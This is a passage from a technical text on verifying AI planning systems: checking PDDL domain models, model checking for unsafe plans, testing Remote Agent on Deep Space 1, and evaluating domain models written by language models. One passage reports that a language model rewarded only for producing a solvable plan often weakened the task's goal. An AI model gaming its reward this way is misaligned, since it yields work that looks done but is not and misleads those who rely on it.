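| Military AI, Britain | Senior officers, with higher approval for the riskiest projects | Ethical and safety assessments; evidence of reliability | Before, and throughout the system's life | A new use or a significant change |

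## Checking the domain model

The approval processes for all these machines leave the developer largely responsible for showing that the domain model is correct. This takes six steps. The easiest come first, since searching a model for unsafe plans is of little use while it still contains spelling mistakes.

| Step | What goes in | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the constraints | Operating rules, specifications, simulators and engineers' knowledge | Rules that conflict or that nobody can explain | Rules that nobody mentions |
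| Write the model | The list of constraints | Rules too vague to turn into conditions | The modeller's own slips |
| Run static checks | The model's text | Undefined names; facts that no action can bring about | A model that is well formed but wrong |
| Hold expert reviews | The model in plain language, with the source of each condition | Conditions that don't match the machine | Surprising combinations of actions |
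| Compare plans with earlier ones | People's plans and the planner's plans for the same requests | A model too strict or too loose for familiar requests | Faults that only unusual requests bring out |
| Search for unsafe plans | The model, a starting state and separately written safety rules | Any sequence of actions that breaks a rule, if the search finishes | Mistakes in the rules; anything the model leaves out |

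### Constraints that keep changing

Mission constraints come from many sources and keep changing after the modeller has written them down. Frank (2013) explains in *The challenges of verification and validation of automated planning systems* that modellers for space missions must therefore keep adding and updating constraints. They must also catch their mistakes quickly, because the consequences of a wrong model in space are very serious.

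Suppose the satellite's engineers later add a third turn, towards a relay satellite. The modeller who writes the new action has to know that it requires the cover to be closed, and can look this up if the team keeps a list linking each rule to every action it governs. The team can also use the list to find which actions to edit when a rule changes, for example if the cover must now be closed at least ten seconds before a turn.

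Frank proposes a modelling environment that runs the planner's plans in a simulator and uses the results to identify modelling errors. Frank reports a trial on a small part of the flight software for LADEE, a NASA lunar probe. A simulator can supply knowledge the modeller lacks, but it will contain the same error as the model if both are based on the same faulty specification.

Modellers often write the domain model in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An effect in PDDL can make a fact true or false, and it is easy to forget to make old facts false. If the turn to the target makes "pointing at target" true but leaves "pointing home" true as well, the satellite points both ways at once in the model. The planner can then reach its goal in three steps, without turning the satellite back home.

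### Static checks and expert reviews

A static check examines the model's text without making any plans. It can catch a model that lets a satellite point in two directions at once, provided someone has stated that the satellite must always point in exactly one. It can also catch mismatched names. If the turning actions require "cover shut" but the closing action produces "cover closed", the check will report that no action makes "cover shut" true.

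Good error messages matter when checking a domain model. In the workshop volume from Fox and colleagues, Becker and Smith describe Planware, a tool that generates scheduling software from models. Planware required a starting value for every parameter, but modellers discovered typos and mismatched types only when the generated code failed to compile. They then had to work out which line of the model had caused the failure.

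If the modeller forgets the "cover closed" condition on the turn home, static checks will not catch the mistake, because every name is still defined and every fact still has an action that can make it true.

An expert might notice the gap, but people are bad at seeing what is missing. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues write in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (2010) that even engineers and scientists have difficulty checking complex planning models by inspection. Reviewers will probably do better if they start from the list of rules and look for each rule in the model. A reviewer who reads "the satellite may turn home when it points at the target" may accept it, but one who has to find every place where the model enforces the rule about the cover will see that the turn home isn't among them.

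### Plans that people made earlier

Many missions already have good plans from human planners. The Earth Observing-1 satellite team, for example, compared its planner's output with past command sequences.

Requiring a planner's output to match a stored plan exactly is a mistake. EUROPA, a NASA planning system, had a test that compared each final plan with a stored plan known to be good. Its developers report in Fox and colleagues' volume that this test was brittle, because a harmless change to the planner or the model could alter the plan completely. Someone then had to check the new plan by hand before storing it.

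A more useful comparison tests the domain model in two ways. The team first checks whether the model accepts the plans that people made, since a rejected plan suggests that it is too strict. The team then gives the planner the same requests and asks experts to judge the results. A bad plan suggests that the model is too loose. The satellite model with the missing condition accepts every old plan, because the operators always closed the cover. The fault appears only when the planner returns a plan that leaves the cover open.

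Researchers can automate both halves when they have a reference model that they trust. *SPAR* (2025), which covers domain models for drones, uses the plan validator VAL to run each model's plans against the other model. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, turn the comparison into a score:

score = ½ × (share of the reference model's plans that the new model accepts + share of the new model's plans that the reference model accepts)

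Suppose the correct satellite model, used as the reference, yields the usual five-step plan, and the faulty model yields both that plan and an unsafe four-step one. The reference model's only plan is valid under the faulty model, but only one of the faulty model's two plans is valid under the reference model. The score is the average of these two fractions, ½ × (1 + ½), or 75%. Few missions have a reference model, so experts normally have to judge the planner's plans themselves.

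### Searching for an unsafe plan

If the model doesn't require "cover closed" for the turn home, a planner that searches for the shortest plan leaves the cover open and finishes in four steps instead of five. If the Sun lies between the target and home, the open camera sweeps across it on the way back.

With twenty targets the saving is much larger. Under the correct model, the plan needs 81 steps, four for each target and one to turn home. If the condition is missing from every turn, the planner opens the cover once and never closes it. That plan takes 42 steps and makes at least 20 turns with the camera uncovered. A planner that is better at finding short plans will exploit a gap like this more reliably.

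A model checker is a program that looks for such violations by exploring every state the model can reach. It needs a safety property, a rule that must hold at all times. For the satellite, an engineer could add a fact called "exposed", which becomes true if the satellite turns with the cover open. The property is then G(¬exposed), where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

The model checker starts from the satellite pointing home with its cover closed, and tries every possible action. After one step the satellite either points at the target or has its cover open. After two steps it can point at the target with the cover open. On the third step it can turn home, which makes "exposed" true. The checker then stops and prints the sequence that led there: turn to target, open cover, turn home. An engineer can use this sequence, called the counterexample, to find the missing condition.

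Cesta and colleagues explain that testing can reveal errors but, unlike a completed search, cannot show that there are none. The same exponential growth that can cause a planner to fail limits this kind of search to models of moderate size.

### Violations that no planner would produce

The three-step counterexample breaks the safety rule but never takes the image, so a planner asked for an image would not return that plan. The counterexample still exposes a real fault in this model, but in other models the planner might never choose any of the plans that violate the rule.

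Shrinah and Eder demonstrate this with a standard planning problem about cave diving. A diver uses one oxygen tank for each swim or photograph, and must never be underwater away from the entrance with no full tank within reach. An unrestricted search finds that a diver can prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to the next chamber and drown. But a plan containing this sequence could not achieve the goal, which is to photograph that chamber and return to the surface. Engineers who treat the counterexample as a fault might add needless restrictions that block good plans, or waste time on it and miss a real fault.

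Their remedy, goal-constrained verification, changes the search in two ways. It looks for a sequence that both breaks the safety property *p* and reaches the goal *g*. It also forbids any further action once the goal holds, because a planner stops there. The model checker receives this property:

*p*′ = ¬(F(¬*p*) ∧ F(*g*))

F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and", so any counterexample to *p*′ must both break the safety rule and reach the goal. On the faulty satellite model, a search for the shortest counterexample now returns the four-step plan that the planner would choose. Engineers can also use a planner to do the search by giving it the usual goal plus the requirement to break the safety rule.

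Shrinah and Eder prove that if this search finds no sequence that both reaches the goal and breaks the rule, every plan for that goal is safe. The search excludes sequences that continue after reaching the goal, but it still covers every plan, because a plan ends when it reaches the goal.

They also conclude that every counterexample the search returns is valid, meaning that it contains no unnecessary steps. This does not follow, because the method removes unnecessary steps after the goal but not before it. Suppose a new rule requires the cover to stay closed while the satellite points home. Under the correct model, the satellite could open and close its cover at home and then carry out the normal five steps. The search would report this sequence because it breaks the new rule and reaches the goal, but a planner that avoids unnecessary steps would not produce it. The search can therefore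 raise false alarms. If it finds no counterexamples, that result is still trustworthy, even for planners that sometimes include unnecessary steps.

In the cave-diving experiment, the model checker Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL searched exhaustively and found no unsafe plan for the full goal. Both had found misleading counterexamples when the goal was missing or did not require the diver to surface. When Spin was given the full goal but could continue after reaching it, the diver surfaced safely with the photograph, then went back in and drowned.

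Two further experiments measured how the goal constraint affected the number of states searched, using artificial models with about a million states each. When violations existed, the goal-constrained search usually examined more states than an unrestricted one, because it could not stop at the first violation and also had to find a route to the goal. When no violations existed, Spin examined fewer states with the goal constraint. MIPS-XXL examined more when the goal was over three steps away, because encoding the safety rule made its model more complicated.

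The main limitation is that each search covers one starting state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder expect many applications to have few goals, but scientists could request about a million combinations of the satellite's twenty targets.

Dismissing a violation because it misses the goal can also be a mistake. Smith and colleagues used Spin on a model in which a spacecraft had to schedule five activities that produced data but had room to store the output of only four. Spin found a schedule that emptied the store too early and left no room for the fifth. Shrinah and Eder call this counterexample invalid because a sound planner would reject a schedule with only four activities. That is true of a planner that must achieve every goal, but many schedulers drop activities that don't fit, and the counterexample is valid for them.

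Replanning causes a similar problem. If scientists cancel the satellite's image just after the cover opens, the planner may receive a new goal of pointing home. Under the faulty model, it plans an immediate turn. That turn completes the three-step sequence that no single planning run would produce. A team whose planner can replan should therefore repeat the search from every state in which replanning might begin.

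### Tools for timeline models

Many planning programs for space missions describe a machine with timelines, each of which records how one part of it changes. Cesta and colleagues worked on MrSPOCK, a planner for the European orbiter Mars Express. One timeline held the spacecraft's mode, such as science, maintenance or communication. Others held its position in orbit and the times when it was in view of ground stations. Maintenance had to last 90 minutes and coincide with the far point of the orbit, and communication had to take place while a ground station was in view.

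The team checked this model by translating each timeline into an automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. They added an observer automaton that moves to a failure state if the timelines break a rule about how they fit together. A model checker could then test, for example, whether the spacecraft always sends data to Earth after a science activity. But some of the mission's rules, including the one that maintenance windows must lie two to five orbits apart, were in MrSPOCK's search code, not its domain model. Checking the model could not catch mistakes in those rules, so the team also checked finished plans.

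*Enriching APSI with Validation Capabilities* describes KEEN, a design environment for timeline planners, and demonstrates it on software for a planetary rover. KEEN uses timed game automata, which include clocks and separate the events the planner controls from those its surroundings control. It checks whether the planner can keep to the rules whatever happens in its surroundings. Suppose the satellite's cover takes between 20 and 40 seconds to close. A model that assumes 20 seconds would allow a turn to start after 30 seconds. The game includes the case where closing takes 40 seconds, so the check rejects that turn.

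PlanWorks helps people find out why a planner produced a particular plan. It stores the planner's decisions in a database and displays the timelines, the constraints and the chain of causes behind each activity. Its developers at NASA paired it with Aver, a language for writing automated tests of plans.

The developers tried both on a model of oil tanks and pipes. One batch of oil started in tank A3 and had to end in tank A2. The only pipe from A3 led to A1. Before seeing any plan, the developers wrote a test that the batch must pass through that pipe. The test failed, and PlanWorks showed that the planner had moved the batch directly into the pipe between A1 and A2, which isn't connected to A3. The modeller had forgotten to require that a pipe be connected to the tank it empties. Once the developers added this constraint, the test passed. This small test found the same kind of omission as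 the satellite's missing condition, without exploring every state.

### Models written by language models

Writing a domain model takes time and skill, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. The results depend heavily on how the researchers define success.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, had two language models write domain models for ten standard planning problems from short descriptions. Planners solved 95% of the test problems using one language model's domain models and 93% using the other's. Experts helped compare the generated domain models with reference versions and found that the generated ones contained, on average, 97% to 99% of the correct conditions and effects.

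The first measure counts a test problem as solved if the planner finds any plan, so the satellite model without its cover condition would score 100%. In a simple domain called Movie, the generated models lacked about 15% of the correct effects, yet the planner still found a plan for every test problem. The second measure has limits too. In the hardest domain, Barman, one language model recovered more than 90% of the 109 conditions and effects, but planners could solve only a third of the problems.

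The way the system corrects errors has the same bias. Planners try the new domain model on one problem, and if they find no plan, the language model revises it. This can restore an effect whose absence prevented a plan, but it gives no reason to restore a missing safety condition, because leaving the condition out makes plans easier to find.

Oswald and colleagues used their stricter two-way score on eight domains, some invented for research so that the language models would not have seen them. Average scores were 44% to 54% without feedback, depending on the language model. The best kinds of feedback, such as telling the language model which known good plans its domain model rejected, raised them to between 51% and 72%. The most successful setup scored perfectly in only 46 of 160 runs, and each score was based on five test problems.

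*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a description that yields a plan has changed the meaning of the task. A small language model wrote both the domain model and the specific problem.

| Approach | Planner found a plan | Plan found and meaning kept | Share of solved tasks whose meaning had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
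| Training that rewarded only finding a plan | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Training that added separate judging and repair roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Rewarding the language model for any plan made it solve more tasks but get fewer of them right. Its most common distortion was weakening the goal. The third approach was much better, but about a fifth of its remaining distortions were omitted constraints, the same type of error as the satellite's.

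A language model can misstate the starting state or the goal even when the domain model is correct. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested this on problems with durations and quantities. Their automatic checks accepted 73% of the problem descriptions, but only 7% matched the reference. A mismatch doesn't prove an error, since a task can have several correct descriptions. However, one of the checks was a second opinion from a language model, which agreed with human judgement in only 13 of 24 cases, little better than chance. It rejected eight faithful descriptions and accepted three unfaithful ones.

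Most of these experiments used small language models, and stronger ones should make fewer errors. But when Rosa and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, acceptance was again often high while agreement with the reference varied. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tests generated files in 23 domains by running the resulting plans, and explicitly does not claim that the files mean the same as the originals.

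Language models may be more useful for repairing a domain model when people supply examples of good and bad behaviour. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines the task by a flawed model, plans that should work and plans that should not. For the satellite, the five-step plan would be a good example and the four-step plan a bad one. Adding "cover closed" as a condition for the turn home would satisfy both. If the turn to the target also lacked this condition, these examples would not reveal it. Past plans and counterexamples from a model checker could provide more examples.

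A team can reasonably use a language model to write a first draft of the domain model, but should put that draft through all six steps. People should write the safety rules separately, because if a language model wrote both, an error in interpreting the description might appear in both.

### The fit with the real machine

All of these checks compare the domain model with something that people have written or built. A domain model would therefore pass model checking if it satisfied the faulty rule described earlier, which stops a satellite with a jammed cover from turning away from the Sun.

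A model can also lack the facts needed to describe a fault. The satellite's cover is either open or closed in the model, but a real cover might stop a few degrees short of closed in the cold and let sunlight in. Searching the model won't find this problem, because the model has no state for a cover that is nearly closed. An engineer who knows the mechanism might raise the possibility, and a test of the cover at low temperature would show whether it happens.

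The team should also compare the durations and power use in the model with test results before launch and with data from the spacecraft afterwards. An optimistic figure can make the satellite turn too early, and a cautious one wastes observing time. After each correction to the model, the team has to repeat the static checks, the comparisons and the search for unsafe plans.

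## Testing the planner, and what tests miss

A planner with a correct domain model can still return a plan that violates the model's constraints, or run out of time before it finds a plan. Developers mostly rely on tests to find out how often these failures happen. Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space 1 in May 1999, is a good case to study because its developers published the design of their tests, the number of bugs each kind of test found, and an account of what went wrong in flight.

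### Remote Agent and its testbeds

Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program that worked out which component had failed. If a fault made the current plan useless, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state, then sent the planner the spacecraft's condition and a start time for the new plan, typically one to four hours ahead. The planner searched for a schedule that met the remaining goals. The ion engine fired for most of the schedule, with breaks to communicate and to photograph asteroids for navigation.

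The most realistic testbeds were scarce and ran no faster than the real spacecraft. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, recall that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore ran most of its tests on cheaper computers with simple simulators. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, give these totals:

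| Testbed | Top speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation with simple simulators | 35 times real time | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
| Flight operating system with simple simulators | 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Flight processor with the mission's own simulators | Real time | 10, run once |
| Flight processor with spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
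| The mission's main testbed | Real time | 2, run once |

Remote Agent exchanged messages with the spacecraft through the same interfaces on every testbed, so the team expected results from the cheap testbeds to hold on the others. This reasoning is good when applied to the planner, which took in a problem and returned a plan, but weaker for the executive, which ran several tasks at once and depended on their exact timing.

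### Two ways to choose tests

Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the health of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of turns. They chose two to ten values to test for each parameter. They could not test every combination, so they used two methods to select a few.

In all-values testing, the tester starts from a baseline that gives a valid plan and changes one parameter at a time until every value has appeared. If parameter *i* has *vᵢ* values, this takes 1 + Σ(*vᵢ* − 1) cases. In all-pairs testing, the tester chooses cases so that, for any two parameters, every combination of their values appears.

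Suppose the tests of the camera satellite vary three things: whether the cover starts closed or open, whether there are one or 20 targets, and whether a turn takes two minutes or 20. There are eight combinations, and each method needs four of them.

| Case | All-values | All-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed, 1 target, 2 minutes | Closed, 1 target, 2 minutes |
| 2 | Open, 1 target, 2 minutes | Closed, 20 targets, 20 minutes |
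| 3 | Closed, 20 targets, 2 minutes | Open, 1 target, 20 minutes |
| 4 | Closed, 1 target, 20 minutes | Open, 20 targets, 2 minutes |

If the planner runs out of time whenever it has 20 targets and slow turns, the second all-pairs case exposes the problem, but the all-values suite misses it. If the planner runs out of time only when the cover also starts open, both suites miss the problem.

All-pairs suites grow slowly as parameters are added. Smith and colleagues give the number of cases as proportional to (*v*/2) log₂ *k*, for *k* parameters with *v* values each. The formula describes growth, not the actual count. For 20 parameters with three values each, it comes to about 6.5, but the suite needs at least nine cases, because any two parameters have nine pairs of values and each case can include only one of them. In general, a suite needs at least *v*² cases, so adding values enlarges it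 much more than adding parameters does. Smith and colleagues estimated that describing almost any set of goals for Remote Agent would take 140 parameters. If each had three values, an all-pairs suite would have 175 cases and an all-values suite 884.

The all-values suite was still useful because its failures were easy to diagnose. If a case failed, the one parameter that differed from the baseline was responsible. An all-pairs case differed from the baseline in many parameters, so it was often hard to see why the planner had found no plan. The testers therefore diagnosed the all-values failures first. If a failed all-pairs case included a parameter value that had caused one of those failures, they provisionally blamed the same bug and looked further only if the case still failed after the fix.

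The final suites had 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases for the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 289. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface cases twice.

Each test cycle took almost six work-weeks, but running the tests took only about half a day. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, mostly because the planner's inputs kept changing, sometimes without notice. They spent another week and a half reviewing results and the rest on bug reports. Keeping new internal parameters out of the test inputs saved more time than a faster computer would have, because it cut disruptive parameter changes from 30 to 10.

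### An oracle written in logic

Nobody could read hundreds of plans for every release, so the team built a test oracle. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, explain how it worked. The oracle loaded a plan's activities into a database, translated each constraint in the domain model into a logical query, and ran the queries on the plan. For example, every period when the ion engine was idle had to end exactly when a period of thrust began:

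∀*x* (Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ Meets(*x*, *y*)))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and Meets means that *x* ends at the moment *y* starts. If a plan had the engine idle from 2:00 to 5:00 but started the next thrust at 5:10, the oracle would find no suitable *y* and report that idle period. The model had more than 200 such constraints, and checking a typical plan took about two minutes. Checking is far easier than planning because the oracle doesn't have to search for a plan.

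A plan can pass a check without exercising the constraint being checked. For example, a plan in which the engine is never idle satisfies the rule automatically, so the oracle reported these trivial passes separately and listed the constraints that each plan had exercised. It also compared each activity with the planner's recorded reasons for it, which helped to reveal mistakes in both the oracle and the plans. Feather also planted errors in good plans to see whether the oracle would catch them. Every team with an oracle should do this, because an oracle that passes every plan can't reveal a planner's errors.

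These queries could not reveal a fault in the model itself, so the team also checked plans against the requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed. Smith also used the oracle to check rules that the modelling language could not express as single constraints. The modellers had split each of these rules into several constraints. Smith wrote each original rule as a single query and checked that the plans obeyed it too.

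### Which tests found which bugs

| Type of bug | Found by all-values | Added by all-pairs | Found by other means | Share found by the two suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The two suites together caught 88% of the bugs that led to a missing or incorrect plan, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. The other bugs were found by the interface tests or by chance during development.

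Testing pairs increased the number of convergence bugs found by 60%, but the number of correctness bugs by only 14%. Smith and colleagues suggest that convergence failures often come from several constraints interacting, so a single unusual value is less likely to cause one. They expected tests of three-way combinations to add even less. However, an all-pairs suite also includes every single value and might have found most of the 129 bugs by itself, so the table does not show that all-pairs testing is a minor supplement.

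These percentages are shares of the bugs that people found. Smith and colleagues admit they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability at delivery. Even the number of known bugs is uncertain. Bernard and colleagues count 580 formal problem reports for the whole of Remote Agent, while Nayak and colleagues mention more than 800 bugs in six months and say that developers often fixed bugs without reporting them. Bernard and colleagues also attribute less than 10% of the planner's reports to its engine, compared with 57 of 193 bugs in the table. A customer comparing suppliers' bug counts should first ask how each supplier counts and classifies bugs.

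One bug that all-pairs testing missed depended on three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next chance to photograph asteroids, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while assembling the software. An equation relating the three quantities would have shown which values to test. The testers had instead chosen values largely by intuition, and the program that combined them did not use the domain model.

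Some of the test values were also wrong. The tests only covered turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour, so no combination of the test values could cover the longer ones.

### A late change of scenario

The tests centred on a 12-hour scenario and a six-day one. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the mission's managers ruled out switching off the camera and limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, so the planner more often had to undo its choices and try others, and it sometimes ran out of time.

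Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, and in another that it caused new convergence failures. Nayak and colleagues support the second statement. They describe problems found in 1999 outside the formal tests. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but could not finish its search in time.

It was too late to rebuild the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the start time. A fault could force the planner to replan from any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. The analysis showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of start times, about 14 minutes in total, and the team prepared a procedure for that case.

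If the team had tested 88 randomly chosen start times and all had worked, it could have concluded only that fewer than about 3.4% would fail. The tighter 0.5% figure depends on the engineers being right that plans between two boundaries behave alike. A team that understands its model well can avoid many tests this way, but it should have someone else check the boundaries.

By then the team was also reluctant to fix bugs. A board of senior members considered 66 proposed changes from January 1999 and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Every fix altered software that had already been through several rounds of tests, and the team had no time to repeat them all. It was often safer to keep a known bug and design the scenario to avoid it.

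### Twenty hours in control

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May. The team was immediately worried because the planner searched along a different path from the one it had taken on the ground. The paths differed because the spacecraft and the testbed had different versions of a file of asteroid targets. The planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal.

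It then made a new plan to cope with a simulated fault, in which the camera's switch appeared to be stuck. According to Smith and colleagues, the planner showed no faults during the experiment. But at about seven the next morning, about 20 hours after the start, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the team ended the run after gathering information about the fault. The run had achieved about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

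By late afternoon the engineers had found the cause, a deadlock. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a message from the other.

### How the deadlock happened

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. Call the tasks A and B. Each does some work when it receives a signal from the other, and then sends a signal back. A signal might arrive while A is busy, so a counter records how many B has sent. Before going to sleep, A compares the counter with the number of signals it has already dealt with. If the numbers differ, A carries on working. If they match, A goes to sleep until the next signal. This usually works, but it can fail as follows:

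1. A has dealt with seven signals and the counter is at seven. The numbers match, so A's next step is to sleep.
2. Before A takes that step, the processor switches to B.
3. B sends its eighth signal. The counter goes up to eight, but A is not yet asleep, so there is nothing to wake.
4. B waits for a signal from A.
5. The processor switches back to A, which goes to sleep without comparing the numbers again.
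6. A will wake only when B sends another signal, and B will send one only after hearing from A.

The remedy is to put both the comparison and the step that puts A to sleep in a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. B's signal must then come either before the comparison, which detects it, or after A has gone to sleep, when it wakes A.

The gap between the two steps is so short that the processor rarely switches tasks during it. Havelund and colleagues report that the error never appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on the flight testbed. By the statistical rule used earlier for clean tests, 300 hours without a failure show only that failures occur less than about once in 100 hours. At that rate, a two-day experiment would still have nearly a 40% chance of failing. Testers also have little control over when the processor switches tasks, so repeating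 a test on the ground may never produce the timing that occurs in flight.

### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The engineers wrote a patch and designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight in about ten hours. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough. They also judged the deadlock very unlikely to happen again during the six hours.

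One failure in 320 hours of testing and flight suggests about a 2% chance of failure in a six-hour run. If the deadlock was more likely on the spacecraft than in testing, one failure in 20 hours of flight suggests about 25%. The managers could not rule out the higher figure, but the decision not to patch was still reasonable. A single command could switch Remote Agent off, and the team had a procedure for achieving most of the objectives even if the deadlock came back. A bad patch, however, might have had effects nobody had prepared for.

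The second run, on 21 May, completed the objectives but also had a fault. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost, so Remote Agent's record of that state was wrong for the rest of the run. This happened to do no harm. Repeating such messages at intervals would have prevented the problem, but the team had left that out of the experiment.

### The same error, two years earlier

In spring 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used the model checker SPIN on another part of the executive. They had it explore every order in which tasks could interrupt each other, so finding an error did not depend on lucky timing. The code tracked conditions that running tasks relied on, such as the camera being on. A background task was supposed to notice if a condition failed and stop the tasks that depended on it.

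Using SPIN, Havelund and colleagues found five errors, four of which arose from tasks interrupting each other in unexpected ways. One had the same form as the later deadlock. If a condition failed just after the background task had checked its counter and found nothing new, but before it went to sleep, the task missed the warning. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section, which would also have prevented the deadlock. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the five errors.

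SPIN explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. Preparing the model took much longer. People spent 12 work-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500 lines in SPIN's own language, and about one more work-week on verification. They simplified the code informally, so the model could have left out some of the code's errors.

This work did not prevent the deadlock because it was meant to try out the method, and the group did not have the resources to check the whole executive. In addition, developers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study ended. Nobody seems to have searched the new code for the old mistake, though a search would have taken much less effort than another formal study.

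After the flight, the group tested whether it could have found the bug. On a Friday, some members started reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know which lines were suspect, built a model of them. By Sunday morning a model checker had found the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because the group knew that the fault involved communication between two processes and recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment still showed that checking a small, well-chosen piece of code could take days rather than months.

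Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had focused too much on testing the domain models and tested the engines only as a side effect. They recommended formal methods to verify the logic of the engines, especially the executive. This is expensive, but the engines stay the same from one mission to the next, so several projects can share the cost.

### Testing without knowing the best plan

An oracle like Remote Agent's can check whether a plan is correct, but not whether a better one exists. Finding the best plan to compare it with may be as hard as the original problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the planner's answers to two related problems.

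For example, any plan that photographs 20 targets also photographs 19 of them. If the satellite's planner returns an 81-step plan for the 20 targets and an 85-step plan for the 19, the tester can tell that the 85-step plan is not the shortest for the 19 without knowing what the shortest plan is. The same comparison can expose a convergence failure. If the planner finds a plan for the 20 targets but none for the 19, the tester knows that a plan for the 19 exists and that the search failed to find it.

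*Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) applies the idea to a scheduler that Panasonic developed for a fleet of delivery robots in Fujisawa, Japan. The scheduler tries to maximise deliveries, but the best schedule is not always known. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question for general planners. The method also works for policies. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to automatically generate pairs of states in which one is easier than the other, so that a policy has a bug if it does worse from the easier state.

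These comparisons cannot replace a safety check. If the satellite's model lacks the rule about closing the cover, the planner produces a 42-step plan for 20 targets and a 40-step plan for 19. The two answers are consistent, but both plans expose the camera.

### Searching for failures in learned policies

Fuzzing means generating large numbers of test inputs by making random changes to existing ones. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The fuzzer takes a test case from a pool, alters it at random and runs the policy on it. If the policy fails, the fuzzer saves the new case. If the policy passes but the case scores well on some measure, such as how close the policy came to failing, the fuzzer adds it to the pool to be altered again.

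In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) used random walks to find starting states for testing policies learned by neural networks. This method found bugs effectively, and it worked better when they steered the walks towards new states or states where the policy performed badly.

The choice of score needs testing too. A fuzzer called MDPFuzz also favoured cases that covered new behaviour. When Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) repeated the original experiments in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, a simpler version without this coverage measure did better at finding faults in most cases.

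A collision in a test does not always mean that the policy made a mistake. Another car might hit a stationary vehicle that had no way to escape. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, therefore call a state a bug only if the policy can reach danger from it and some other policy would have been certain to stay safe. Their method has three stages:

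- A fuzzer looks for runs that end in danger. Where an action can have several outcomes, it favours those that bring danger closer.
- An oracle searches for a different policy that would have stayed safe from states along the run.
- A final search works backwards through the run to find the decision that made danger possible to reach whatever the policy did next.

Suppose the satellite's policy opens the cover when the Sun is about to enter the camera's view, and the cover sometimes jams open. The satellite cannot turn with the cover open, so once the cover has jammed, no later decision can save the camera. The fault is the decision to open the cover, which an engineer would miss by looking only at the last action before the damage.

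In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the steered fuzzer found many more dangerous runs than uniform random sampling. The oracle could often find a safe alternative very quickly, sometimes by changing the policy's decisions at most once in any run. Proving that no safe alternative existed was harder. These results hold only for the simulated model.

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) use such tests during training. A team that does this should keep a separate set of tests for the final assessment, since the policy may have learned to handle little beyond the training cases.

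Fuzzing should also suit planners that search. A fuzzer could alter goals, durations and start times, and favour cases in which the planner had to undo many choices, since it is then close to running out of time. Fuzzing might well have found Remote Agent's three-parameter bug without anyone working out the equation.

### Staged testing in 2026

Spacecraft developers still test in stages from simple simulators to real hardware, much as Remote Agent's team did. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

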